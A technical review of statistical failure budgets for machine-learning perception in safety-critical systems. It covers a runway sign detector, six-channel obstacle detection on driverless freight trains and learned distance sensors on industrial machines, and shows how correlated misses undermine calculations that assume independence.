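Let $p$ be the probability that the network misses the sign in any one image, and suppose for now that the misses are independent. The system confirms a sign when it has at least six detections in 12 images, so it fails when there are seven or more misses. There are $\binom{12}{i}$ ways to choose which $i$ images are misses, and each has probability $p^i(1-p)^{12-i}$. Adding these up gives

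$$\Pr(\text{sign missed})=\sum_{i=7}^{12}\binom{12}{i}\,p^{i}(1-p)^{12-i}$$

Pai sets the limit for $p$ at 0.1. The probability of exactly seven misses is then 792 × 0.1⁷ × 0.9⁵, or 0.000047, and eight or more add 0.000003. The total is 0.00005, a quarter of the budget. The total reaches the full budget when $p$ is 0.124, which Pai takes as the maximum for the network's generalisation error. Both figures are correct to the precision he gives.

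The choice of six detections is a compromise, as the alternatives show:

| Detections needed in 12 images | Chance of missing the sign if p = 0.1 | Highest p that meets the 0.0002 budget |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 | 0.0005 | 0.083 |
| 6 | 0.00005 | 0.124 |
| 5 | 0.000003 | 0.172 |

A lower threshold allows a less accurate network but causes more false alerts. If the network wrongly detected a sign in 5% of empty images, independently each time, the six-detection rule would produce a false alert in about one window in 90,000, and the five-detection rule in about one in 5,400.

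Dmitriev and colleagues required five detections and allowed a miss probability of 0.19 per image. Pai reports that they used a Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare events, and calls the justification weak. He is right that the binomial distribution suits a fixed number of images better, but the Poisson distribution does not explain why the limit of 0.19 is so lenient. With an average of 12 × 0.19 = 2.28 misses, the Poisson probability of eight or more is 0.0025, more than ten times the budget of 0.0002. Meeting the budget under the Poisson distribution would have required a limit of about 0.13. The binomial probability is 0.0004, which is still twice the budget and happens to equal the allowance for missed signs before it was halved.

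One of Pai's additional requirements is inconsistent with the others. He defines a tolerable miss ratio for each window as the average number of misses plus one standard deviation, divided by 12. This gives 0.187, which allows two misses in a window of 12 images. But a network that meets the 0.1 limit exactly, with independent misses, will have three or more misses for about 11% of signs, breaking this requirement even though it satisfies the safety objective by a wide margin.

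The binomial model also makes a stricter budget look easy to meet. If the budget were a hundred times smaller because the system acted without a pilot, the limit on $p$ under the same six-detection rule would fall only from 0.124 to 0.0615. Halving the network's miss rate would make the system a hundred times safer, because the main term in the sum contains the seventh power of $p$. This result depends on the seven misses being independent.

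### How a margin of 0.024 becomes 26,393 images

To allow for test uncertainty, Pai requires a measured miss rate of at most 0.1 and a true one of at most 0.124. He uses half the difference of 0.024 as the tolerance and keeps the other half as a safety margin. With a tolerance of 0.012 and a shortfall in confidence of 0.001, Hoeffding's inequality gives

$$n\ge\frac{\ln(2/0.001)}{2\times0.012^2}\approx 26{,}393$$

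Engineers can use this procedure to size the test set but not the training set, though Pai writes that it works for both. He cites the union bound, but his formula leaves out the bound's term for the number of possible models, which is needed to size a training set. For a network with one million 32-bit parameters, that term raises the requirement from 26,393 images to about 77 billion.

On test images, the 0.024 covers only test uncertainty. The measured miss rate of 0.1 already includes both model-level error and training-sample error. The budget therefore has no separate entry for training-sample error, although Pai discusses the generalisation gap at length.

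The shortfall in confidence, which Pai set at 0.001 to be in proportion to the safety objective, also exceeds the budget if engineers add it to the failure probability, as Braband and Schäbe did in their left-right example. It alone is five times the component's 0.0002. This is easy to fix with more images. If the true miss rate is at most 0.112, the system misses at most 0.000105 of signs, which leaves 0.000095 for the shortfall. The formula then requires about 34,600 images, roughly a third more than before.

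The engineers could also use fewer images by replacing Hoeffding's inequality with the normal approximation to the binomial distribution, as Pai suggests. With the original tolerance and shortfall, and counting only errors in the dangerous direction, they would need about 6,600 images.

Both calculations assume independent images. Because successive video frames are not independent, the testers should take only one image from each approach to a sign. At two signs per flight, collecting 26,393 images would take more than 13,000 flights. Repeated visits to the same few airports would still not sample the variety of signs and weather the aircraft will meet.

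### Misses that come together

The images in the window, like those in a test video, are not independent. If a sign is faded, half hidden by grass or in front of a low sun, the network will probably have trouble with it in every image. In the extreme case, it detects a sign in all 12 images or in none. The window then does not reduce the chance of missing a sign, which stays at 0.1, or 500 times the budget.

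Much weaker correlation is enough to cause a problem. Suppose each sign has its own miss rate, which varies from sign to sign around an average of 0.1 according to a beta distribution, a standard model for an uncertain proportion. For a given sign, misses in different images are independent. The correlation between any two images in a window then determines how often the system misses the sign:

| Correlation between two images | Chance of missing the sign | Multiple of the budget |
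| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.00005 | 0.25 |
| 0.011 | 0.0002 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 0.0022 | 11 |
| 0.1 | 0.0081 | 41 |
| 0.5 | 0.073 | 363 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 500 |

A correlation of about 0.011, which would be hard to measure, uses up the whole budget. The beta distribution is only one possibility, but a simpler example leads to the same conclusion. Suppose a few signs are invisible to the network, and it misses the others in about 10% of images. The budget allows a fraction of 0.00015 of signs, or about one in 6,700, to be invisible. Those signs would raise the miss rate per image by about 0.00015, an eightieth of the tolerance in the test. A test of single images therefore could not distinguish an acceptable system from one with ten times as many invisible signs as the budget allows.

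(Differences within a window are harmless by comparison. The sign looks almost 30% larger in the last image than in the first, so the network should miss it less often towards the end. If the misses are independent and average 0.1 over the window, such differences make seven misses slightly less likely than the binomial formula predicts.)

Research on other detectors suggests that misses cluster in time. *TRIM* (2026) describes a monitor that uses the internal activity of a 3D object detector for road vehicles to predict failures up to 1.5 seconds ahead, with only a modest loss of accuracy. That is somewhat longer than the whole runway window. The evidence is indirect because the monitor predicts that the detector will miss some object but doesn't identify which one. In *Following the Flow* (2026), several detectors tracked small objects using cameras that record changes in brightness, and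 they found their targets in short bursts separated by periods with few detections. Neither study involved runway signs, but a correlation below 0.011 would be surprising for a sign detector.

Engineers working on cars have used the same binomial step. In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) analysed a vehicle that approaches a stopped car and checks for it ten times a second with a laser scanner. The software stops tracking the car after nine misses in a row, and another five images without braking can make a collision unavoidable. They therefore treated 14 misses in at most 55 images as dangerous. In ordinary scenes, the detector missed the car ahead in 5.2% of images. To allow for the finite test, they used the upper limit at 99% confidence, 6.7%. The binomial formula then gave about one dangerous sequence in 87,000 approaches.

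Crowded scenes contributed almost 90% of the calculated risk, although the measured miss rate there was slightly lower, at 4.5%. The test set contained only 67 such images, so the allowance raised the rate to 11%. The budget calculation thus showed the engineers that they needed more test images of crowded scenes.

Salay and colleagues assumed independence, which they consider appropriate for typical cars but not for unusual ones. If the detector misses an unusual car once, it will probably keep missing it, so they recommend a separate formula for such cars. A separate formula would also help with runway signs, provided that somebody can say in advance which signs are unusual and how common they are.

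The opposite approach is to assume the worst about correlation. *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues, 2020) studies a simple car that brakes if it detects an obstacle in any one of several images. The paper bounds the chance that the car misses the obstacle in every image by the lowest miss probability for a single image, which amounts to assuming that the other images don't help. If there is less than one obstacle per 100 kilometres and the detector misses fewer than one in 1,000 in a single image, there will be less than one collision per 100,000 kilometres, however the misses are correlated. The paper assumes independence only to prove that a car is *unsafe*, because a car that fails its target even under this favourable assumption will fail it in reality.

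By that standard, Pai uses independence in the wrong direction. For his rule, the worst case is worse than full correlation. A failed window contains at least seven misses, and the average window contains 12 × 0.1 = 1.2, so up to 1.2/7, or 17%, of windows could fail. To guarantee the budget whatever the correlation, the network could miss at most one image in about 8,600, whereas he allows one in ten. Few detectors could do this at the far end of their range. The true requirement lies somewhere between these two figures, and the binomial model does not help find it.

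### Whether a requirement needs a true model

Pai acknowledges that consecutive images are correlated and that the independence condition is not met. He says he uses the binomial model to set requirements, not to verify that a system meets them. Verification must use realistic, correlated data and check every requirement, including the first, which limits the probability of missing a sign to 0.0002.

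Under this reply, the aircraft is still protected, because a developer who tests the complete component on real approaches will find out if it misses too many signs, whatever model produced the limit of 0.1. But the limit no longer serves the usual purpose of a derived requirement, which is that meeting it, along with the other derived requirements, is enough to meet the requirement for the whole. A network that misses 10% of images meets its requirement, and the counting rule can be programmed perfectly, yet the component may still miss signs hundreds of times more often than allowed.

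Pai's second argument is weaker. He concludes that requirements based on random behaviour represent the tolerable worst case, because random behaviour lies between perfect behaviour and consistent failure. But if consistent failure is worse than random failure, those requirements do not cover the worst case. His statement that the requirements meet the safety objective "by construction" is true only for a system that behaves as the binomial model assumes.

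The limit is still useful as a first check. If miss rates vary from sign to sign, a network that misses more than about 12% of images will exceed the budget even without any further correlation. A developer can therefore reject such a network after a simple test on single images. In Vaicenavicius and colleagues' terms, the limit is a necessary but not sufficient condition for safety.

Sufficient evidence has to come from whole approaches. By the formula for a test without failures, about 15,000 independent approaches in which the system confirms every sign would show, at 95% confidence, that it misses fewer than 0.02% of signs. At the 99.9% confidence that Pai uses, the number is about 34,500. Collecting this evidence is less extra work than one might expect, because his test of single images already requires 26,393 independent images. If each comes from a separate approach, the testers could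 record the whole window. The test would then cover the network, the counting rule and the correlation together, without a binomial model.

However, the developer needs a system that misses fewer signs than the budget allows. A system that misses 0.00005 of signs, a quarter of the budget, still has slightly less than an even chance of completing 15,000 approaches without a miss. The test approaches also have to include faded signs and winter mornings in realistic proportions.

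### Dividing the error between robustness and the rest

Pai thinks safety engineers should consider robustness, a model's ability to cope with disturbed or abnormal inputs, together with generalisation, although machine-learning researchers usually treat the two separately. If a network fails because of glare or a dirty lens, he takes this as a sign that the developers inadequately described the operating conditions and their probabilities. Similarly, a lack of robustness in conventional aviation software counts as a defect in the requirements.

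He therefore proposes to include abnormal inputs in the operating profile and to divide the generalisation error $R_p(f)$ into two parts:

$$R_p(f)=R_p^{(r)}(f)+R_p^{(g)}(f)$$

The first part is the error from failures of robustness, and the second is the remainder. For the sign detector, the two would have to add up to no more than 0.124. Pai leaves the method for future work and suggests basing the first part on how often abnormal inputs occur and cause a failure.

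This would improve on a budget that ignores abnormal inputs, but it does not separate model-level error from training-sample error. A network may fail in glare because the training set contained too few images with glare, or because glare leaves too little information in the camera image for any network to find the sign. More data would help only in the first case, but both failures would count towards robustness.

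The division also has the problem of correlation, probably in its most serious form, because disturbances tend to last. If a dirty lens affects one approach in 50, and the network then misses the sign in 60% of images, robustness failures contribute 0.012 to the generalisation error. This is less than a tenth of the ceiling, so the allocation looks ample. But on those approaches the system fails to confirm about two signs in three, even if the misses are otherwise independent. It therefore misses 1.3% of all signs for this reason alone, more than 60 times its budget.

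## Obstacle detection on driverless freight trains

A proposal for driverless freight trains gives the same scene to six detectors, whereas the runway sign reader uses one network to examine many images of the same sign. The proposal relies on the detectors not to miss the same obstacle. Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023) calculated in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* that six camera-based detectors, each of which misses one obstacle in 25, could together meet SIL 3. A follow-up report, *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Peleska, Brüning and colleagues, 2023), corrected one figure and added confidence limits. The result depends on the detectors' misses being independent, and the researchers' proposed test cannot establish that they are.

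### The hazard and its limit

The trains would run on ordinary open lines at up to 120 km/h, with nobody on board. Gleirscher and colleagues chose this limit because they knew of no published failure probabilities for camera-based detection on faster trains. Driverless metros have run for decades, but on secured tracks where unexpected obstacles are rare.

The hazard is that the detector reports "no obstacle" when one is present. The tolerable hazard rate is set at one per ten million hours, the upper limit of SIL 3, on the grounds that a freight train collision endangers fewer people than a passenger train collision. The ATO-RISK research project, whose risk analysis Braband co-wrote, also treats SIL 3 as the strictest level needed. The railway standards do not yet set a figure for trains this automated.

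The detector can fail dangerously only when there is something to detect. Gleirscher and colleagues assume that an obstacle or a degraded camera image occurs twice a day, or 2/24 times an hour. If we count each of these events as an obstacle, the target allows a PFD of 10⁻⁷ ÷ (2/24), or 0.0000012, which is one missed obstacle in about 833,000.

### Gaps in training as a missing class

Obstacles can look different in endless ways, so Gleirscher and colleagues divide the network's possible input images into equivalence classes. Two images that the network classifies as obstacles belong to the same class only if one can be changed gradually into the other without the network classifying any image along the way as clear track. These classes need not match human categories, so two photographs of cows may be in different classes, while a photograph of a cow and one of a van may be in the same class.

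A gap in the training data appears as a missing class, which is a set of images that show real obstacles but belong to no class the network treats as an obstacle. For example, if no training image showed a fallen pylon, the network may report a clear track whenever one appears. The engineers need an upper limit on how often such images occur.

This is closer to a separate entry for training-sample error than anything in the analysis of the braking aid. But it doesn't isolate that error, because model-level error can also cause a network to lack a class.

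### How many images reveal an unseen class

The test for missing classes comes from the coupon collector's problem, which asks how many packets a collector has to buy, on average, to own every type of coupon. If there are $\ell$ types and type $i$ turns up with probability $p_i$, the expected number is

$$E(X)=\int_0^\infty\Big(1-\prod_{i=1}^{\ell}\big(1-e^{-p_i x}\big)\Big)\,dx$$

Here each packet is an obstacle image from a database, and the coupon inside is the image's equivalence class. The engineers draw images at random until every known class has appeared, and repeat this many times. They then suppose that there is one more class, drawn with probability $p_u$, and scale down the other classes' probabilities so that the total remains 1. From these they calculate how many more images they would need to find the extra class. If they test that many more and every image fits a known class,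 they conclude, with a stated confidence, that no such class exists.

Suppose a network has three classes, which make up 50%, 30% and 20% of obstacles. By the formula, it takes an average of 6.7 images to see all three. If there is also an unseen class that makes up 1% of obstacles, it takes an average of 100.3 images to see all four. A test of 100 images is too small, because it has a 37% chance of containing no example of the unseen class. Engineers need 299 images for a 95% chance of including at least one.

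The integral contributes very little to this answer. A class with a probability of 1% takes 100 images to find on average, and the three common classes add only a third of an image to that average. The 299 comes from the formula for a test without failures. Peleska and colleagues later concluded that the coupon collector's formula was less important and that simulation was easier.

The test is also hard to reconcile with the error rate in the rest of the 2023 paper. If a network misses 4% of obstacles, about one image in 25 will fall outside the known classes, so almost any run of the test will find a missing class. Gleirscher and colleagues would retrain the network if "a substantial number" of images did not fit, but they do not specify the number.

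The analysis assumes a large database of obstacles on tracks, from which engineers can draw independent images at random. For the conclusion to apply to a real railway, the database must also contain every kind of obstacle, in the proportions that trains will meet. If it has no images of a fallen pylon, even a million draws will not reveal that the network has no class for one. If engineers compile the database from the same list of obstacle types as the training set, it will have the same gaps.

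According to Peleska and colleagues, no public set of railway obstacle images existed at the end of 2023. They tried out their method for finding classes on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits.

### Six channels and two levels of voting

The design groups the six detectors into three modules, each with two channels that have separate cameras, processors and power supplies. One channel uses conventional image processing and the other uses a neural network. A module reports an obstacle if either channel detects one. The three modules use different software and differently trained networks. A final voter brakes the train as soon as the modules disagree, so the train continues past an obstacle only if all six channels miss it.

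Published results suggested to Gleirscher and colleagues that neither kind of channel currently misses less than 2% of obstacles, and their example uses 4%. If the misses are independent, the probabilities multiply:

| Part of the detector | Probability of missing an obstacle | Hazard rate per hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One channel | 0.04 | 3.3 × 10⁻³ |
| One module | 0.0016 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Two modules that must agree | 2.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ |
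| Three modules that must agree | 4.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

The 2023 paper gives 6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour for one module, but its own inputs yield 2/24 × 0.0016 = 1.3 × 10⁻⁴, the figure that Peleska and colleagues give. The mistake does not affect the final result, which comes directly from the 0.0016.

The final rate of 3.4 in ten billion hours is almost 300 times better than the target. Each channel could miss 10% of obstacles and the six together would still meet SIL 3. But the rate leaves out the final voter, and the extra modules do not reduce the voter's own failures. A voter that meets SIL 4 may fail dangerously almost once in 100 million hours, about 30 times the rate calculated for the six channels. The sum of the two rates is still within the target.

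The calculation assumes each channel has only one chance to detect each obstacle. This is cautious because an approaching train takes many images, and one early detection is enough to stop the train.

More images also mean more false alarms. In an example by Peleska and colleagues, a channel wrongly reports an obstacle in about 4% of images of empty track. If six channels do this independently, at least one raises a false alarm in 22% of empty scenes, and the train brakes. Their model uses ten images a second, and at that rate the train would hardly move. A practical design would wait for several detections in a row before braking, and its safety would then depend on how misses cluster in time, as with the runway signs.

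Peleska and colleagues suggest that agreement between two of three modules could eventually be enough, which would reduce needless stops. If the channels failed independently, each could miss no more than about 2.5% of obstacles under this arrangement.

### When one module misses, how often do the others?

The margin of almost 300 exists only if the modules' misses are independent. Each module misses 0.0016 of obstacles, and the target allows the whole detector to miss 0.0000012. To meet the target, fewer than about one in 1,300 of the obstacles that one module misses can also be missed by both of the others. If the misses were independent, the proportion would be one in 390,000.

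One in 1,300 is a demanding limit. Engineers who assess redundant hardware often assume that a few per cent of failures have a cause that affects every channel. If only 1% of a module's misses had such a common cause, the hazard rate would be 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is 13 times the target and meets only SIL 1.

Common causes need not be all or nothing. Some obstacles are simply harder to see than others, and all the channels will tend to miss the hard ones. As with the runway signs, suppose that the miss rate varies from obstacle to obstacle according to a beta distribution, with an average of 0.04, and that the six channels are otherwise independent:

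| Correlation between any two channels | Obstacles missed by all six | Hazard rate per hour | Multiple of the target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 4.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.003 |
| 0.035 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 |
| 0.1 | 4.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 35 |
| 0.3 | 1.7 × 10⁻³ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 1,400 |

With a correlation of 0.3, all six channels together are no better than one module with two independent channels.

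Some correlation seems likely because all six channels use cameras. A grey object at dusk has little contrast in any camera image, whatever program processes it. Gleirscher and colleagues recognise bad weather as a common cause, but expect at least one channel in a module to detect that fog, snow or a sandstorm has spoiled its images and to report a fault that stops the train. This is plausible for dense fog, which makes successive images identical and shapeless, but less so for a light mist that hides only distant objects. The researchers mention radar and laser scanners as a way to reduce the hazard rate further. These would probably help mainly because they fail in different conditions from cameras.

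The training data can also be a common cause of failure. If the three networks learn from the same collection of images, they will share its gaps, even if the engineers train each network differently. Suppose one obstacle in 1,000 is of a kind missing from the collection, and all three networks miss it. The three conventional channels can still detect it. If each channel independently misses 4% of these obstacles, the gap adds only 5 × 10⁻⁹ to the hourly hazard rate, which is well within the target.

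Gleirscher and colleagues would also allow a module to consist of two differently trained networks. If all six channels were networks with the same gap in their training data, none would detect the missing kind of obstacle, and the hazard rate would be 8 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, more than 800 times the target. Replacing a conventional channel with an equally accurate network could therefore make the detector far more dangerous, even though the product of the six error rates would stay the same.

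### The test on pixels

Gleirscher and colleagues propose a statistical test of whether a module's two channels are independent. For each test image, an algorithm identifies the pixels essential to each channel's answer and records them as a map of ones and zeros. The engineers then apply a chi-squared test, which checks whether two outcomes occur together more or less often than chance would explain. If the two channels' maps depend on each other, the engineers retrain the network or change its structure. If not, they conclude that the channels miss obstacles independently and multiply the error probabilities.

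This conclusion doesn't follow, because the test compares where the channels find their evidence, not when they fail. Two good channels that both detect a cow on the left-hand rail should both rely on the pixels that show the cow, so their maps will depend on each other and the pair ought to fail the test. Two channels that both miss obstacles at dusk could still pass it if one relies on an obstacle's outline and the other on its surface texture.

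A chi-squared test is also hard to apply in practice, because it needs a reasonable number of cases for each possible outcome, and a map of only 100 pixels has about 10³⁰ possible values. The engineers would have to condense the maps first, and the paper does not explain how. Finding no dependence would be weak evidence that none exists, especially in a small sample.

Testing the misses themselves would be better. In 10,000 obstacle images, two independent channels that each have a 4% error rate should miss about 16 of the same obstacles. If their errors had a correlation of 0.035, they would miss about 29 of the same obstacles, and a chi-squared test would very probably detect the difference. Engineers could use this test to reject a design whose channels clearly fail together.

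However, it would not reveal a rare blind spot. If one obstacle in 100,000 is invisible to all six channels, the hazard rate is eight times the target, but the correlation between two channels is only about 0.0002. A sample of 10,000 images would probably contain no such obstacle.

Testing the whole detector would give the most direct evidence, and would not require assuming that its channels are independent. By the formula for a test without failures, the detector would have to detect about 2.5 million independent obstacles without a miss to show, at 95% confidence, that it meets the target. But a hundred trains that each meet two obstacles a day would take 34 years to encounter that many.

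The paper acknowledges that EN 50129, the railway signalling standard, accepts redundancy as a safety argument only for random hardware faults. It therefore proposes certifying the detector under ANSI/UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, which lets engineers include errors from imperfect learning in the failure model. ANSI/UL 4600 permits this use of redundancy but has no numerical limits like safety integrity levels (SILs), so the paper takes its target from an approach that doesn't accept it.

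### Confidence limits for one channel

The 0.04 in the 2023 paper is an assumption about what networks can do. Peleska and colleagues explain how engineers could verify it for a particular network. They make the worst-case assumption that the network misses every obstacle in an unseen class, so they add the probability of such a class to the measured miss rate. They then put an upper confidence limit on the total.

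The simplest method ignores the network's internal structure and counts misses. If the engineers observe a miss rate $\hat p$ on $n$ independent obstacle images, the upper limit is approximately

$$\hat p+\frac{1}{2n}+z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

where $z$ is 3.09 for 99.9% confidence. To keep the margin above a measured rate of 0.04 down to 0.001, they need 367,702 images. Peleska and colleagues also add the shortfall in confidence to the failure probability, as Braband and Schäbe did. The channel's total is then 0.04 + 0.001 + 0.001, or 0.042, and the hazard rate for six independent channels rises only from 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ to 4.6 × 10⁻¹⁰.

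Such precision is unnecessary. If the channels are independent, each can miss 10% of obstacles, and about 300 images are enough to show that a network with a measured miss rate of 4% is below that limit. Knowing one channel's miss rate to within 0.001 does not help much if the channels are not independent. The other 367,000 images would be more useful for recording which obstacles several channels miss together.

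The researchers prefer a second method, which uses the equivalence classes. They worry that images that look varied to people may not be independent samples for the network and may leave parts of it untested. They therefore test in batches, each large enough to contain every known class. This method also includes classes of obstacles that the network is known to miss, which resolves the conflict between a 4% error rate and a search for missing classes.

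This example uses invented data because no suitable images were available. It assumes ten types of obstacle, with at most two on the track at once, which gives 55 combinations. Each combination has three classes, making 165 classes of missed obstacles and another 165 of false alarms. By the coupon collector's formula, it takes an average of 52,617 images to see every class at least once. In simulations, a batch of 90,000 was always enough. Five batches, or 450,000 images, gave a miss rate of 0.020 with an upper limit of just under 0.021.

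That rate, 0.02, is a share of all images, and half of the images in the example show no obstacle. The share of obstacles missed is twice as high, about 0.04, and the hazard calculation requires this higher figure. Using 0.02 instead would underestimate the hazard rate by a factor of 64, because the calculation raises the error to the sixth power.

If none of the 225,000 obstacle images in this test belongs to an unseen class, the formula for a test without failures gives 99.9% confidence that unseen classes make up less than 0.00003 of obstacles. That fraction is negligible compared with the 4% of obstacles that a single channel misses. But if the same class is missing from the training data of all six channels, 0.00003 is about 25 times the target PFD for the whole detector. The test is therefore too small to rule out a dangerous gap shared by all six channels.

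### Trials with a trained network

Adding a conventional program to check a real trained detector made a simulated train less safe in *Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control* (Gruteser, Roßbach and colleagues, 2024). The researchers ran 500 simulations for each version of the system, in which the train drove through a shunting yard and read signals. At each step, they gave the detector a video frame of the real track, chosen to match the train's position and the state of the signals.

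Without any protection, every run was safe, but only because the network kept detecting stop signals that were not there and the train stopped almost at once. The researchers then added a map of known signal positions. The system ignored signals detected elsewhere and stopped the train if the network found none where one was expected. The train made good progress, and 82.8% of runs were safe. The researchers also added the conventional checker, which looks for expected features such as contours in each detected sign. It eliminated the false detections but rejected many correct ones, and the share of safe runs fell to 63.0%.

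The system accepted a signal only when the checker and the network agreed, whereas in the freight train's modules either channel can report an obstacle. Suppose two channels each miss 4% of obstacles, independently of each other. If either can raise the alarm, the pair misses 0.16%, but if both must agree, it misses 7.8%. A conventional channel protects against the network's misses only if it can raise the alarm on its own.

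These percentages do not predict the safety of real trains. The network was custom-made, the images came from a small set of videos, and the study covered signals, not obstacles. The study also did not measure how often two independent channels miss the same object, because the checker examines only what the network has found.

In September 2026, *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, by employees of the train maker Alstom, found that the 80–99% accuracy AI models typically aim for is insufficient to meet the hazard rates required by safety integrity levels (SILs). It gave an obstacle on the rails as its example of a case with no room for error. But accuracy per image and hazard rate per hour are different quantities, and in theory six independent channels that are each 96% accurate meet SIL 3. Engineers judging such a design need to know how often different detectors miss the same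 obstacle, which they cannot work out from any single detector's accuracy.

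## Industrial machines: a learned distance sensor and an automated guided vehicle

The runway and railway detectors report whether an object is present, but many industrial machines also have to measure how far away a person is. A distance sensor can detect the person and still fail dangerously by overestimating the distance. Morikawa and Matsubara (2020), in *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components*, proposed treating a learned distance estimate like the reading of any other safety sensor. The readings scatter around the true distance, and the failure budget limits how often they may fall too far from it.

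The limit comes from IEC TS 62998-1, a specification for sensors that protect people near machinery. According to IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2019), older sensor standards cover particular technologies, such as optical sensors in indoor factories, while the general functional safety standards give too little guidance on whether a sensor will detect a person in difficult conditions. The specification was meant to fill the gap between them for makers of guided vehicles and service robots.

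### From an hourly limit to a margin in centimetres

The specification sets a minimum for $P$, the probability that a reading falls within its permitted error range:

$$P > 1-\frac{L}{D}$$

Here $L$ is the limit on dangerous failures per hour (PFH) and $D$ is the number of demands per hour, so $L/D$ is the tolerable chance of a dangerous reading at each demand.

If a machine may fail dangerously at most once in a million hours, the upper limit of SIL 2, and people approach it ten times an hour, the tolerable probability of a dangerous failure per approach is one in ten million. Only overestimates of the distance are dangerous, since an underestimate makes the machine stop early. If the errors follow a normal distribution centred on zero, one error in ten million exceeds 5.2 standard deviations on the dangerous side. With a standard deviation of 5 cm, the margin is 26 cm, so a machine that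 has to stop when somebody is 2 metres away must stop at a reading of 2.26 metres.

For sensors in frequent use, IEC has also worked out fixed values for six performance classes, which Morikawa and Matsubara reproduce. The margins below follow from the same normal distribution:

| Performance class | Tolerable chance of a dangerous reading | Margin in standard deviations | Margin for a 5 cm spread |
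| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2.4 × 10⁻³ | 2.82 | 14 cm |
| B | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.26 | 21 cm |
| C | 3.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 4.53 | 23 cm |
| D | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.03 | 25 cm |
| E | 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 5.45 | 27 cm |
| F | 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ | 5.85 | 29 cm |

Class E corresponds to SIL 3. Dividing the SIL 3 limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour by the fixed class E value of 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ gives four demands an hour, so the fixed value is too lenient for a busier machine. If somebody approached every minute, a sensor that only just met class E would give 1.5 dangerous readings in a million hours, which is SIL 1. Engineers with a busy machine should use the formula instead of the table.

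The formula also allocates the entire hourly limit to the distance estimate, leaving nothing for the electronics or the brakes. The calculation is easy to correct. In the SIL 2 example, allocating only a tenth of the limit to the estimate increases the margin from 26 to 28 cm.

A wider permitted error range makes the required performance easier to achieve, because more readings fall inside the range, but it also means the machine has to stop while people are farther away. Morikawa and Matsubara mistakenly write that a wider range makes the performance harder to achieve.

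### Where the training sample enters

If the engineers measure the scatter on fresh data from the machine's real surroundings, the scatter already includes training-sample error, as does any valid test result for a finished model. Morikawa and Matsubara do not specify which data to use, but they require new measurements after every retraining.

Training-sample error may barely affect the standard deviation. For example, a network might estimate distance from a single camera partly by how tall a person appears, and all the people in its training images might be standing. It may then treat a kneeling worker 1.2 metres tall as a standing person 1.7 metres tall who is farther away. If the worker were 2 metres away, the network would estimate 2.8 metres, an error three times the margin.

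If one demand in 10,000 involves a kneeling worker, the chance of a dangerous reading is at least one in 10,000, a thousand times the limit. Yet these errors raise the overall standard deviation only from 5 to 5.07 cm, which adds less than half a centimetre to the margin. A test with 1,000 random readings would have a 90% chance of including no kneeling worker. More images of kneeling people would probably fix the fault, but the engineers could not tell from the calculation that they should collect them.

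### Few readings and heavy tails

The formula does not specify how to establish $P$, so an engineer could allow for limited data when calculating it. Morikawa and Matsubara do not do this in their example, where they treat the standard deviation as known. If the engineers estimate the mean and standard deviation from 20 readings and still use 5.2 standard deviations, the average chance of a dangerous reading is more than 300 times the limit. With 100 readings it is six times the limit, and with 1,000 it is about 20% above the limit. The prediction interval from the left-right example corrects this by raising the margin to 8.1 standard deviations for 20 readings, 5.6 for 100 and 5.24 for 1,000. A few hours of measurement can therefore solve the problem if the errors are normal.

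Heavier tails are much harder to deal with. Suppose the errors have the same 5 cm standard deviation but follow a Student t distribution with five degrees of freedom, which produces large errors more often. The chance of exceeding 26 cm on the dangerous side is then about one in 1,800, more than 5,000 times the limit of one in ten million. Meeting that limit would require a margin of about 1.5 metres.

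Engineers could detect tails this heavy. Among 10,000 readings, about 36 would be off by more than four standard deviations in either direction, whereas under a normal distribution fewer than one would be. They would miss rarer departures, like the kneeling workers. If the engineers knew the mean and standard deviation exactly but nothing about the shape of the distribution, the smallest margin that guaranteed a failure probability of at most one in ten million would be 3,162 standard deviations, or 158 metres.

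Counting dangerous readings directly would instead take 30 million independent demands at 95% confidence, by the formula for a test without failures, or 3 million hours at ten demands an hour. The normal distribution is an assumption used in place of this evidence, as it was for the left-right classifier at SIL 4.

Morikawa and Matsubara compare the method with four others: a separate safety monitor, three or more redundant models, an assessment of the development process, and a record of safe use. They score each for cost and difficulty, where lower is better. The sensor method and the record of safe use both score 5, while redundancy scores 11. The sensor method's score seems to include the work of measuring but not of justifying the tail, which is most of the task for the stricter classes. They acknowledge that industry has little experience with the method, and recommend combining it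 with techniques that explain a model's decisions.

### What IEC asks of trained algorithms

According to its *Safety of machinery* (2023), IEC added guidance on algorithms in a third part of the specification because the first assessments under the original had shown a need for it. The definition of a machine learning model includes even a straight line fitted to data. A simple threshold also counts if its value comes from training data and a machine learning model applies it, so the left-right classifier would probably fall under these rules.

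IEC (2023) requires manufacturers to use training data of assured quality and to verify how the data influence the sensor's ability to detect objects. They must also check that their tests represent the intended use. If the surroundings or the use change later, they need a way to analyse whether the training data already cover the change. These rules should lead a careful manufacturer to consider kneeling workers, but they do not specify how to measure the influence of the training data or how much of the failure budget to allot to it. The probability limits are still those of the 2019 specification.

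Those limits also apply only to the objects the sensor is designed to detect, and IEC chooses the range of objects by looser standards. Sensors that use near-infrared light have trouble with dark clothing, so IEC suggests in an annex the darkest clothes each class should handle when the sensor has to detect parts of the body. For class A, these clothes reflect 10% of the light. IEC calculated this figure by taking the median from a survey, 58%, and subtracting three standard deviations of about 16% each. For classes D, E and F the figure is 2%, which IEC considers the lowest technically achievable.

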